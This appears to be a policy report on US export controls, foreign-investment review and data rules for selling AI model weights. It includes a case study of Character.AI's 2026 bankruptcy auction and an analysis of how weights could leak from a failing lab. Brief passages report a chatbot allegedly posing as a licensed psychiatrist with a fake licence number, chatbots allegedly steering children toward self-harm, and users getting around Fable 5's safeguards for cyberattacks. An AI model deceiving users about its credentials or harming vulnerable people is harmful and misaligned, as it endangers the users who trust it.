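| Forbidden end uses | Technology that the exporter knows is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence in certain countries | Depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans |
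| Letters to single companies | Whatever BIS names in the letter | Can come at any stage of a sale |

China isn't among the barred destinations for unlisted technology. As written, the rules appear to let an ordinary Chinese company that is on none of the lists buy the weights of an American frontier model and download them in Shanghai without an export licence, provided the seller has no reason to suspect a forbidden use. CFIUS might object if the purchase also included the business. BIS would very likely step in as soon as it heard of the sale, but nobody would have to report it, and sending the file might take a few hours.

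The law also counts some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a lab in California gives a foreign engineer access to controlled technology, this is a deemed export to the engineer's home country. Green card holders are exempt. Since model weights are no longer on the list, a lab usually needs no licence to let its foreign staff work with them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for many of these staff, with an exception for some permanent employees. A lab that designs its own chips may still need a licence for foreign staff who work on them, because advanced chip technology is still on the list.

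These rules almost entirely stop applying to weights once they are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights after release, and that export controls then have to be applied elsewhere. A lab that needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign company could therefore lawfully give them to everybody. A bankruptcy estate has no reason to give away its main asset, but a board might do so before the company files for bankruptcy.

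A BIS rule requiring developers to get a licence before publishing model weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and calls for any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. A confidential sale to a single buyer seems much less like speech than publication does.

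### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without first writing a new rule. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the more dangerous Mythos 5 with safeguards added for public use. Reports soon appeared that users could get around the safeguards and use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. On June 12 the department imposed export controls on both models and ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

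Anthropic had no way to restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On June 26 the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Customers got Fable 5 back around the start of July. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it might collect citizenship information. HSF Kramer describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

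The exact legal basis for the Fable 5 order is unclear, and the department does not appear to have published its reasoning. HSF Kramer connects the order with "is informed" letters, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. BIS can send them without public rule-making, which fits the speed of the order. Category 4E091 still existed in June, but it would have been an awkward basis after the department had promised for a year not to enforce it.

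It would also have been a poor fit, because Anthropic's customers never received the weights, only answers to their requests. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity is not subject to its rules, since the provider sends the user no technology. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale raises these doubts about the November chip rule, but they apply at least as well to an order that stopped people from using a chatbot.

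The courts may yet take up the question, because Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access. Anthropic did not sue but cooperated with officials until they lifted the controls.

A letter that blocked a sale of weights would have a stronger legal basis, because a lab that sends the file to a buyer abroad is exporting technology. BIS could therefore probably halt a foreign transfer of a frontier model within hours, even though no standing rule mentions weights.

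Bidders have reason to worry about a letter from BIS, which could come the day after closing, whereas CFIUS can rarely reopen a deal it has cleared. If the new owner were a foreign fund with foreign engineers, an order like the one for Fable 5 would lock out the people who were meant to work on the model. Anthropic went 18 days without full access to its newest models and recovered. A bankrupt lab that lost the revenue from its best model for that long might not be able to pay for its computers, and it would have few engineers to spare to build a nationality check.

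Talking to officials beforehand may not help much. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a model's release, and stated that it created no licence requirement. Anthropic showed the government its model early, but the government still imposed controls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the US runs essentially a licensing regime while denying it, with officials apparently improvising the rules. An estate that wanted foreign bidders would do better to ask BIS for a written answer before the auction, though it might not get one in time.

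### Companies half-owned by listed parties

The Entity List names particular companies, so a listed company could avoid its restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule to close this gap, extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that a bidder falls under the rule if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

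The Affiliates Rule is not in force in December 2026. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, in a document that also provided for its automatic return (BIS, 2025). Just before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the delay to the trade truce with China, under which Beijing suspended limits on rare earth exports in exchange. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) warns that the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. A foreign buyer half-owned by listed companies could therefore receive weights without a licence in December but need one for the same transfer in late January.

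Even when it returns, the Affiliates Rule will leave gaps. It is based on ownership rather than control, so it would not automatically cover a bidder in which a listed company held 40% of the shares and most of the board seats. It also excludes American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party. A listed Chinese company could therefore set up a Delaware subsidiary to buy weights inside the United States without an export licence, though the subsidiary would need a licence to send them to its parent. Only CFIUS would have a clear power to object at the time of purchase.

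### The Justice Department's rule on personal data

User data falls under a separate Justice Department rule. Since April 8, 2025, the rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", initially China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers transfers to foreign companies that are based in those countries or have at least half their ownership there, and to foreign individuals who live there or work for those companies or the countries' governments.

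The meaning of "bulk" depends on the kind of data. The rule covers health or financial data for more than 10,000 people, biometric identifiers such as voice prints for more than 1,000, and combinations of more ordinary identifiers for more than 100,000. It still applies if names are removed or the data is encrypted. A popular chatbot company probably holds health data on far more than 10,000 Americans.

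Companies may not sell such data to a buyer the rule covers. They may give a covered employee, supplier or investor access to the data only if they meet government security requirements. Other foreign buyers, such as one from Abu Dhabi, must agree by contract not to resell the data to a country of concern or a covered person. These restrictions add to bankruptcy law's limits on selling customers' information.

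Selling a model can also transfer data, because models memorise some of their training data. In one Justice Department example, a chatbot can reproduce health data from its training. A company that knowingly licenses the chatbot to a covered person may break the rule even without handing over a database. A lab that trained its model on users' conversations should test how much of them the model will repeat before offering the weights to a buyer with Chinese owners.

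### An example with an Abu Dhabi fund

Suppose a Delaware company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund buys a bankrupt lab's best model and keeps the weights on servers in Texas.

The purchase itself needs no export licence, because the weights pass from one American company to another without leaving the country. The Affiliates Rule would not apply even if it were in force, since the buyer is American and the fund is not a listed party. The Justice Department's rule also treats the buyer as American, so the lab can transfer user data to it if the bankruptcy court agrees. The November chip rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. CFIUS could still make its clearance subject to conditions on copying and access, and it would have good reason to, because the other rules require so little.

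The fund then sends ten engineers to Texas on temporary visas: six Emiratis, three Indians and a Chinese citizen. Giving them the weights releases technology to foreign nationals, but the standing rules generally require no licence to release unlisted technology to any of the ten. BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter, as the Fable 5 order suggests. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the company might have needed licences for all ten.

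The Justice Department's rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person, so the Chinese engineer can also see user data while he works in Texas. If he moves back to Shanghai and keeps his job, he becomes a covered person, and the company has to meet the security requirements or cut off his access to the data.

Other engineers stay in Abu Dhabi and log in from there. If they download the weights, the company has exported them. If they can only send the model questions and read its answers, BIS's older advice suggests there is no export, though the department was stricter about foreign users of Fable 5.

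Finally, the fund asks for a copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi. This is an export, but the standing rules don't seem to require a licence if the recipient is unlisted and the use is civilian. The company would have to check both the recipient and the use, and any promise to CFIUS to keep the weights in the United States would still bind it. The weights remain subject to US rules after they arrive, so anyone who later passed them from Abu Dhabi to a listed Chinese company would need a licence.

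The fund may find it harder to get chips to run the model on. In July 2026 BIS announced that it was easing export controls for the UAE, but the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going there, except when the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A fund that already had enough chips in Abu Dhabi would not have to wait for new ones.

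The November chip rule also limits what the fund can do with the model abroad. Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. A data centre that starts doing so later needs a licence too. The National Law Review puts this threshold at 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. According to WilmerHale, the rule can also apply when the data centre's direct customer is acceptable but provides AI models to a company in a barred country. So if the fund ran its American model in Abu Dhabi and sold access to a large Chinese company, it might need a licence because of the chips, even though it needed none for the weights. A Chinese customer that used the model only for its own staff could probably stay well below 758 chips.

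## The Character.AI bankruptcy of October to December 2026

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, is the closest thing so far to a distressed sale of an AI lab together with its models. In the autumn of 2026 Disney hired most of the company's staff and agreed to buy a licence to its technology. The app, the brand and the AI models were to go to a company less than three weeks old. Nobody has shown that a foreign state backs that company, but at first only the seller knew who its backers were, and the contract reportedly allowed foreign investors whose names nobody else would learn.

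### How the money ran out

Character.AI spent more on running its models than it earned from users. *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (Spider's Web, 2026), a Polish account of the court papers, puts the computing bill at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, the bill came to $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million.

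The $10 million in computing costs dates from an earlier year than the $5.3 million in revenue. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026) dates the record revenue to August 2026, when subscriptions brought in $2.8 million and advertising $2.5 million. The company had cut its computing costs by then, so the gap was narrower than the two figures suggest. In August it earned about 44 cents per active user and spent about 58 cents on computing.

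On these numbers, the business was improving. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put revenue in mid-2025 at about $30 million a year, enough to cover a quarter of that year's computing costs. By August 2026, revenue covered about three quarters of computing costs. The company had simplified its models, moved some work to cheaper infrastructure, laid off staff, put adverts in the app and started charging for extras.

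Users complained about more adverts, usage limits and changes to the available models, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026). The app had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS, and roughly 12 million when the company filed for bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Those who remained spent about two hours a day on average talking to chatbots, and every reply cost the company money.

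Computing and wages explain only about half of the losses of $8 million to $9 million a month. Pay and benefits came to $19.7 million over the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.5 million a month. Adding the computing bill brings the total to $9.5 million a month. Revenue in the best month was $5.3 million, so these two expenses account for a loss of a little over $4 million. Legal costs are an obvious candidate for the rest.

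Character.AI faced many lawsuits. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued it in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families. Kentucky sued that month, alleging that the chatbots had led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes both cases). An investor had to consider legal claims of unknown size as well as the company's monthly losses.

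In August 2025 Character.AI was still discussing a sale, or a funding round of a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, but neither happened. Finance.ua reports that the company approached 28 potential partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, and said it would wind down the platform if it found no buyer willing to keep it running, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). It also hoped to use the bankruptcy to settle all the legal claims together, including investigations by American states and foreign regulators.

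### Disney hires the staff first

In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots that imitated characters from *Frozen*, *Star Wars* and Marvel, and Character.AI said it had removed the chatbots. A year later Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer.

The two companies had a contract before the bankruptcy. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* refers to a transition services agreement dated September 18, which was 24 days before the petition. One of its attachments is an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement". The attachment's title suggests that Disney paid something in advance and got a period of exclusive talks in return, though the notice doesn't describe the terms.

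Disney also wanted the technology deal to go through the bankruptcy court. Court filings show that it made this a condition because Character.AI was short of cash and faced mounting legal risks, according to Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. If Disney had bought the licence privately, creditors might later have argued that it had paid a failing company too little, and families and states might have tried to hold Disney liable for what the chatbots had done. A court order approving the sale free and clear of other people's claims protects the buyer much better.

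Sixty-six of Character.AI's 86 employees, including the former chief executive, moved to Disney, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years. Laughing Place's *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees* adds that those who stay can share a $30 million retention pool. It isn't clear whether the $180 million includes that pool.

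Disney's offer of $60 million a year for 66 people came to about $900,000 each. Character.AI had been spending about $30 million a year on its entire staff. To keep people until the auction, the estate could not have come close to matching Disney's offer.

The creditors were to receive $20 million from Disney for the licence, one ninth of what the departing employees were to receive. This shows that Disney valued the staff most, although the comparison is a little unfair because wages pay for future work. PYMNTS reported that the start-up's employees had become its owners after Google's 2024 deal, so some of the people Disney hired probably also held shares that the bankruptcy was about to make worthless.

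The licence is worldwide, perpetual and non-exclusive. According to Legal Reader (2026), it covers parts of the company's AI technology and its safety systems, but not the platform or users' chats. Like Microsoft's licence from Inflection, it protects the new employees from trade secret lawsuits.

Character.AI then had about 20 people to run a service with millions of users. Disney agreed to let the staff it had just hired help during the transition, so any other buyer of the platform would at first depend on Disney's engineers.

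State attorneys general argued that the sale process favoured Disney and that Disney's hiring had damaged other bidders' prospects. They also objected that Disney would get the valuable technology and experienced people while the bankrupt company kept the legal responsibilities. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, also objected to the process.

The judge let the sale process go ahead on November 4. He deferred a decision on the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated to protect themselves from certain claims. The states objected to the Disney licence itself on November 11.

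Disney's final purchase includes "certain Company claims" along with the licence, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The company did not identify these claims in the announcement. If they include claims against Disney or the people it hired, Disney could choose never to pursue them, which would protect it in much the same way as a release. The judge would have reason to ask about this before approving the sale.

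### A bidder formed the day before

Disney's bid left the platform without a buyer. The bidding rules allowed Character.AI to name further stalking horses for the assets Disney didn't want, and on Saturday, November 14, it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before. The two sides had presumably begun negotiating before the company was formed. Buyers often form a new company for a single purchase, so the company's recent formation alone is no sign that anything is wrong.

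Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain existing obligations. If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive a break-up fee of $350,000, or 3.5% of its cash offer.

The deal was unusually secretive. On November 19 Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. It argued that disclosure could reveal sensitive investment plans and make it harder for the buyer to compete in AI. According to the attorneys general, the contract named no parent company or investors, and it allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn.

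IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the states were also bothered by a hiring term. The only person the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it. A buyer might reasonably want the lawyer who knows about all the lawsuits, but that lawyer would then have a personal interest in which bidder won, and the public would have to rely on the company's word that there was no other connection.

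The backer's identity stayed secret for only a few days. The US Trustee and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman both objected to the choice of Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. Giella (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that they withdrew their objections once a court filing disclosed the backer. Giella identifies it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Russ describes it as an affiliate of the private equity firm Octave, and CNA calls it a venture fund.

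The judge said on November 24 that he would accept Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder. Rival bids were due at noon the same day, so other bidders had very little time to learn whom they were bidding against.

The decision also limited later objections. Under the court's notice, parties could object to the winner of the auction at the final hearing only if the winner was not a stalking horse. Once Smirks and Pangs had that status, opponents had much less room to object to who it was, though they could still object to how the auction had run and to changes in the stalking horse's contract. A foreign buyer that wanted to avoid questions at the end of a sale would therefore benefit from becoming the stalking horse early, but it would first have to satisfy the judge, as Octave did by coming forward.

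### The states' objection

On November 24, the day of the judge's decision, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged the sale of the platform. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the objection in a press release. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the release and notes that it refers to a coalition of 45 in one sentence but lists 42 participating offices. The group included Republicans and Democrats. Texas, which had been investigating Character.AI since August 2025, is not on Giella's list.

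The states were mainly worried about the chats. The sale would have included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was attached to a user's profile, with IP addresses and possibly other location data. The company had also given risk scores to users it had flagged. Some users, including children, had discussed suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and self-harm with chatbots posing as therapists or physicians.

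The states read the contract as letting the buyer disregard Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and hand the data to an affiliate or a later buyer without notifying anyone. They wanted the judge to reject the terms, refuse Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and deny the break-up fee. At the least, they said, any sale should leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

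A new owner of this kind can be hard to trace. If Smirks and Pangs had bought the chats in December and sold them to another company in March, the terms the states described would not have required anyone to report the second sale. Any foreign-ownership check at the auction would have covered only the first buyer.

The states also complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not given to the court, the states or users. Sellers normally tell bidders about such risks in confidence, because bidders need to know them to price the company. But in this case, the company had not told some regulators who were investigating or suing it over the same failures.

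### What the privacy policy promised

Character.AI's privacy policy contained two conflicting statements. Whether bankruptcy law's special protection for personal information covered the chats depended partly on which one applied.

The states quoted the first, which says "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". An ordinary user would probably take that to mean nobody could buy the chats. Bonta said that selling them would be illegal under federal and California law.

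The second term allows the company to disclose the information it collects, including chat transcripts, voice recordings, images and videos, in connection with a sale of the company or its assets. CBS News reported this term when the company filed. Bot Mutiny argues that the term prevents the states from using the bankruptcy rule, because the rule applies only when a company has promised not to transfer the information.

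The two statements can be reconciled, because a company might promise not to sell its users' data as a line of business and still reserve the right to pass all of it to a new owner. Most people would understand the sale of an ordinary shop and its customer list that way. But many of these chats were closer to a therapist's notes, which seem different. Under the 23andMe decision, the formal policy is what counts, but that doesn't settle the matter, because both statements appear to come from Character.AI's formal policy.

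The states also had arguments that didn't depend on the bankruptcy rule. Federal law restricts what companies may do with personal information from children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. California and other states have their own rules on selling personal data, and the 23andMe ruling helped the coalition because it left such laws in force.

At the coalition's urging, the court ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed. According to Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, the ombudsman's review covers sales of accounts, chats and sensitive personal information, as well as AI-related assets and the running of the platform. The ombudsman could therefore examine the models too, but a consumer ombudsman would not normally ask whether a foreign government might want the models.

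### The auction and the company's reply

Character.AI held the auction on December 1 and announced the results the next day.

| What was for sale | Winner | Opening offer | Winning offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, and certain legal claims | Disney | $20 million | $20 million |
| App, website, brand, AI models and adult users' accounts | Smirks and Pangs | $10 million in cash, plus certain obligations | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in total |

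Smirks and Pangs therefore had to offer almost two and a half times its opening cash bid. The company valued the rest of the winning bid at a little over $7 million, some of which may be obligations the buyer agreed to take on. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder and can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

The higher price weakens one of the states' complaints about Disney. Disney's early hiring may have deterred some bidders, but at least two companies still competed for the platform. Nobody can tell how much they would have offered if the engineers had still been there.

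Together the two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the low end of the company's estimate of its debts. That is under 2% of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid for its licence and the founders two years earlier. Creditors will probably not be repaid in full, particularly if the families and states with claims against the company win large sums.

The company answered the states in the announcement. It denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer" and said that Smirks and Pangs would continue to operate the platform. It said that information would move with the platform so that users could still find their accounts, characters and old conversations, and that the buyer was committed to keeping its safety and privacy standards.

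Character.AI also excluded all accounts of users under 18 and the associated data from the sale, a concession the states had asked for as a minimum. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* describes the exclusion as an apparent answer to the states' concerns. It probably made little difference to the buyer, because the company had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025.

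The exclusion depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, and a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date may be recorded as an adult. The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the excluded data. Somebody will have to store or delete it after the company has sold its platform and lost most of its staff, and some of it may be evidence in lawsuits.

The models may contain traces of children's chats as well. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI While Desperately Fighting to Stop* recalls that Character.AI and its investors once promoted a "closed-loop" approach, in which the company continuously fed users' conversations back into its model as training data. It isn't publicly known whether the models in the sale were trained on minors' conversations. If they were, leaving the accounts out of the sale would not remove what the models had learned.

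The concession also doesn't cover adults, whose roughly 19 million American accounts would still go to the new owner if the states' figures are right. The company's assurance about privacy standards would protect those users much better as a term of the sale contract, with a penalty for breaking it, than as a sentence in an announcement. A buyer who intends to keep the promise should be able to accept that term fairly easily.

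Neither sale was final in early December. The judge was due to consider both on December 7 and 8, and the parties planned to close around December 31. Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on January 1, so the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, might have to comply with them from its first full day as owner.

### Whether any foreign money is involved

The buyer appears to be American. Octave is a New York firm, the company it set up is registered in Delaware, and no report has named a foreign government or company among its investors. The attorneys general complained that the contract allowed undisclosed foreign investors, but they did not claim to have found any.

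The judge and the public learned that Octave was backing the bid, but investment firms generally manage other people's money. Neither the judge nor the public appears to have learned who had invested in Octave's fund, or whether other investors would put money directly into Smirks and Pangs.

The term about foreign investors may have an ordinary explanation. A seller needs to know about a buyer's foreign owners to work out whether the parties must file with CFIUS, and investors often want that information kept private. But telling only Character.AI the names leaves the checking to a company that badly needs the sale to go through and so has little reason to look hard for problems.

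CFIUS might be able to review even a minority foreign stake in Character.AI because of the conversations the company holds. But if Octave manages the money and its foreign investors have no say and no special access, there may be nothing for the committee to review.

It is unclear whether the sale contracts contain a CFIUS condition. Character.AI's announcement doesn't mention CFIUS, but it says that both sales depend on "customary closing conditions", including the court's approval, and buyers and sellers often treat regulatory approvals as customary. Any CFIUS filing would be confidential.

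The planned closing is too soon for a full CFIUS review, but the shorter declaration process might just fit if the parties filed before the auction or straight after it. This is weak evidence that the parties think either that they don't need clearance or that they can get it quickly.

At the August rate, the estate would lose between $21 million and $24 million in the eighty days from the petition to the planned closing, nearly as much as Smirks and Pangs is paying in cash. The real figure is probably lower because Disney took over most of the payroll. Even so, losses over another ninety days for a foreign buyer's review might have used up most of that buyer's offer.

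A bankruptcy watchdog, a privacy ombudsman and state consumer-protection officials forced Octave into the open. No federal security agency appears to have commented publicly on the sale, whereas in the iRobot case the government told the court that CFIUS might step in. If Character.AI had held no data on children, fewer officials might have asked who was behind the bid.

### Why the models were a small part of the sale

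Character.AI was no longer a frontier lab when it failed. It had stopped developing its own foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses) after its founders left for Google in 2024. According to Futurism, Anand told Wired in August 2025 that the company "gave up" on the founders' aspirations and relied on models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama.

These are open-weight models that Character.AI fine-tuned, or trained further, to play characters and hold long conversations. The fine-tuned versions may be very good at that and useful to a rival chatbot company. But a foreign government that wanted a capable general-purpose model could download the original models for free, so it would have little reason to enter the auction.

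The sale may also include models that Character.AI built itself before the founders left, though the announcement doesn't list them. Those models would be more than two years old and far behind the best systems of late 2026. Google has held a licence to the technology since its 2024 deal, so the new owner could not expect exclusive use of it.

Most of what Smirks and Pangs agreed to buy was a well-known app and its audience. Its cash bid works out at about $2 for each of the app's roughly 12 million monthly users, including under-18s, whose accounts it won't receive. That price is almost no help in estimating what a bidder would pay for the weights of a leading model, which could be the main reason to bid for a frontier lab. Character.AI had already lost its best researchers, was adapting other companies' models and had a reputation that would frighten many buyers away.

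The security problem was different too. An undisclosed foreign owner of Character.AI could have read what millions of Americans told a chatbot about their health, relationships and worst moments. That is a good reason to check ownership, and it resembles the concern behind the forced sale of Grindr, but the data would have helped the owner build advanced AI much less than a frontier lab's model weights would. CFIUS or the court could also have reduced the danger by keeping the data out of the sale, as the company did with the children's accounts. A frontier lab could not exclude its weights in the same way, because they are what bidders would want.

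## How model weights could leak during a bankruptcy

A bankrupt frontier lab would have to keep its weights secret until a buyer took over, with less money and fewer staff than before. The weights have leaked if a copy reaches anyone whom the law or the lab meant to exclude. Leaks often involve theft, but they can also happen when a licensee breaches its contract by passing the file to a sister company, or when a liquidator sells a storage drive that nobody has wiped. A sale that the court and the relevant agencies allow is a lawful transfer rather than a leak, even if the buyer is a foreign state and security officials object to the result.

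*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtains a model's weights could remove its safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says stolen weights are like open-weight models, except that they may have none of the usual mitigations.

No frontier lab appears to have gone bankrupt, so there is no known case of a frontier model leaking that way. But leading models have leaked from solvent companies. RAND, an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for it, and somebody soon posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both copies seem to have come from people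 with permission to hold them rather than from a break-in.

A leak from a bankrupt company might never become public, because the company has few people left to notice it and no future business to protect by suing. Even solvent companies often don't disclose attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

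### Bidders who look but don't buy

Before an auction, the seller gives possible buyers access to a data room, a store of confidential documents. At a frontier lab, these might describe how the lab trained its model, what the training cost and where the model fails. Bidders have a fair reason to ask for this information, because their offers can't depend on later inspection. But every losing bidder keeps what it has learned. A rival lab might find that knowledge worth the cost of bidding, and a foreign company could join the auction without intending to win.

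The usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement, in which bidders promise to use the documents only to prepare an offer and to destroy them afterwards. The judge can back the agreement with an order, which makes a breach contempt of court. This works fairly well against an American company with assets that a court can seize, but badly against a foreign company that does no business in the United States. Even against a domestic rival, the estate would have to prove that the rival's next model improved because of something its engineers read in the documents.

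The seller can reduce the risk of a leak by showing bidders less. It can start with a summary, open the detailed documents only to bidders who have made a serious offer, and give the most sensitive ones to outside experts who report their conclusions but not the details. Bidders don't need a copy of the weights before the sale closes, because they can test the model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the lab's servers. RAND recommends limiting how many queries one account can make, because someone with enough answers may be able to imitate a model.

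A lab with one bidder and three weeks of cash is less able to limit what it discloses than a lab with five bidders, and may hand over whatever the bidder asks for. If the bidder is foreign, showing controlled technology to its engineers can also count as a deemed export, though technology that is not on a control list rarely needs a licence.

Secrets can also get out through court papers, which are normally public in a bankruptcy. Section 107 of the Bankruptcy Code requires the judge to protect trade secrets and confidential research or commercial information when an interested party asks, usually by sealing a document or blacking out parts of it. Nobody files model weights in court, so sealing mostly protects descriptions of the technology and its security. Sealing can also hide information that outsiders need. Character.AI cited commercial sensitivity when it asked to keep its bidder's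 backer secret, and a state-backed buyer could do the same.

The estate might sell the lab's know-how without noticing. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes a new market for bankrupt companies' internal messages, emails and code records, which AI developers want as training data. At a frontier lab, those messages would include years of engineers explaining how to build the model. A bidder who lost the auction for the weights could buy the archive instead. Spencer Fane recommends searching such archives for other companies' trade secrets before a sale, mainly to avoid lawsuits. A lab would also need to search for the lab's own secrets, which would be much harder to separate out.

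### Staff who leave

Security staff are likely to leave a failing lab early, because other AI companies want them and a bankrupt employer can promise them very little. With too few of them left, alerts go unread, departed colleagues' accounts stay open, and nobody knows which machines still hold copies of the weights. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a danger, since one forgotten copy can expose the weights however well the others are protected.

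The estate can pay people to stay. Bankruptcy law severely restricts retention bonuses for directors and senior managers, but a judge can approve them for ordinary employees if the circumstances justify the cost. Paying five security engineers an extra $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million, a small sum compared with the value of a frontier model. But the lender that funds a company through bankruptcy usually controls its budget, and it may not want to pay for security if it expects to be repaid either way.

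Departing staff could copy the weights, but they can take knowledge far more easily. Frontier weights can run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect if someone is monitoring for it. Know-how is much more compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a lab can't lock it in one place. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a competitor that learned techniques a year ahead of its own could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing it would otherwise need.

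Employment contracts usually require departing staff to keep secrets and return files. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the thief acts for a foreign government. These duties survive the bankruptcy, but the right to sue belongs to the estate, which may have no money for a lawsuit or may sell the claim to a buyer who never sues.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that face state attackers, calls for people with the most sensitive access to remain under restrictions after they leave. A company that no longer exists can't check whether its former engineers comply. Engineers may also lawfully use their general skills in a new job, so much of what a foreign employer gains by hiring them isn't a leak.

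### A host that is also a creditor

When a lab rents its computers, the cloud company that owns them has physical possession of the lab's weights. The cloud company may want those weights because the lab owes it a great deal of money by the time it fails. It may also build competing models, hold a licence or plan to bid.

The bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from seizing the lab's property, so a host that took the weights as payment would be breaking the law. A large host also has a strong commercial reason not to take them, since few customers would trust a company that had seized a debtor's files. A small or foreign host might worry less about the law or about losing customers.

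Model weights are at risk when a hosting contract ends, even if the host is honest. The host should delete the weights, but backups can survive for months, and a lab that has lost its engineers can't easily check whether any copies remain.

Encryption protects stored weights well if only the lab holds the keys. It helps much less while the model is running, because ordinary chips work on decrypted data. RAND therefore recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even during use, though in 2024 it judged the technology not yet ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that chipmakers' security claims still excluded physical attacks. A host is well placed to carry out such an attack because the machines are in its building.

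### Licences that add up

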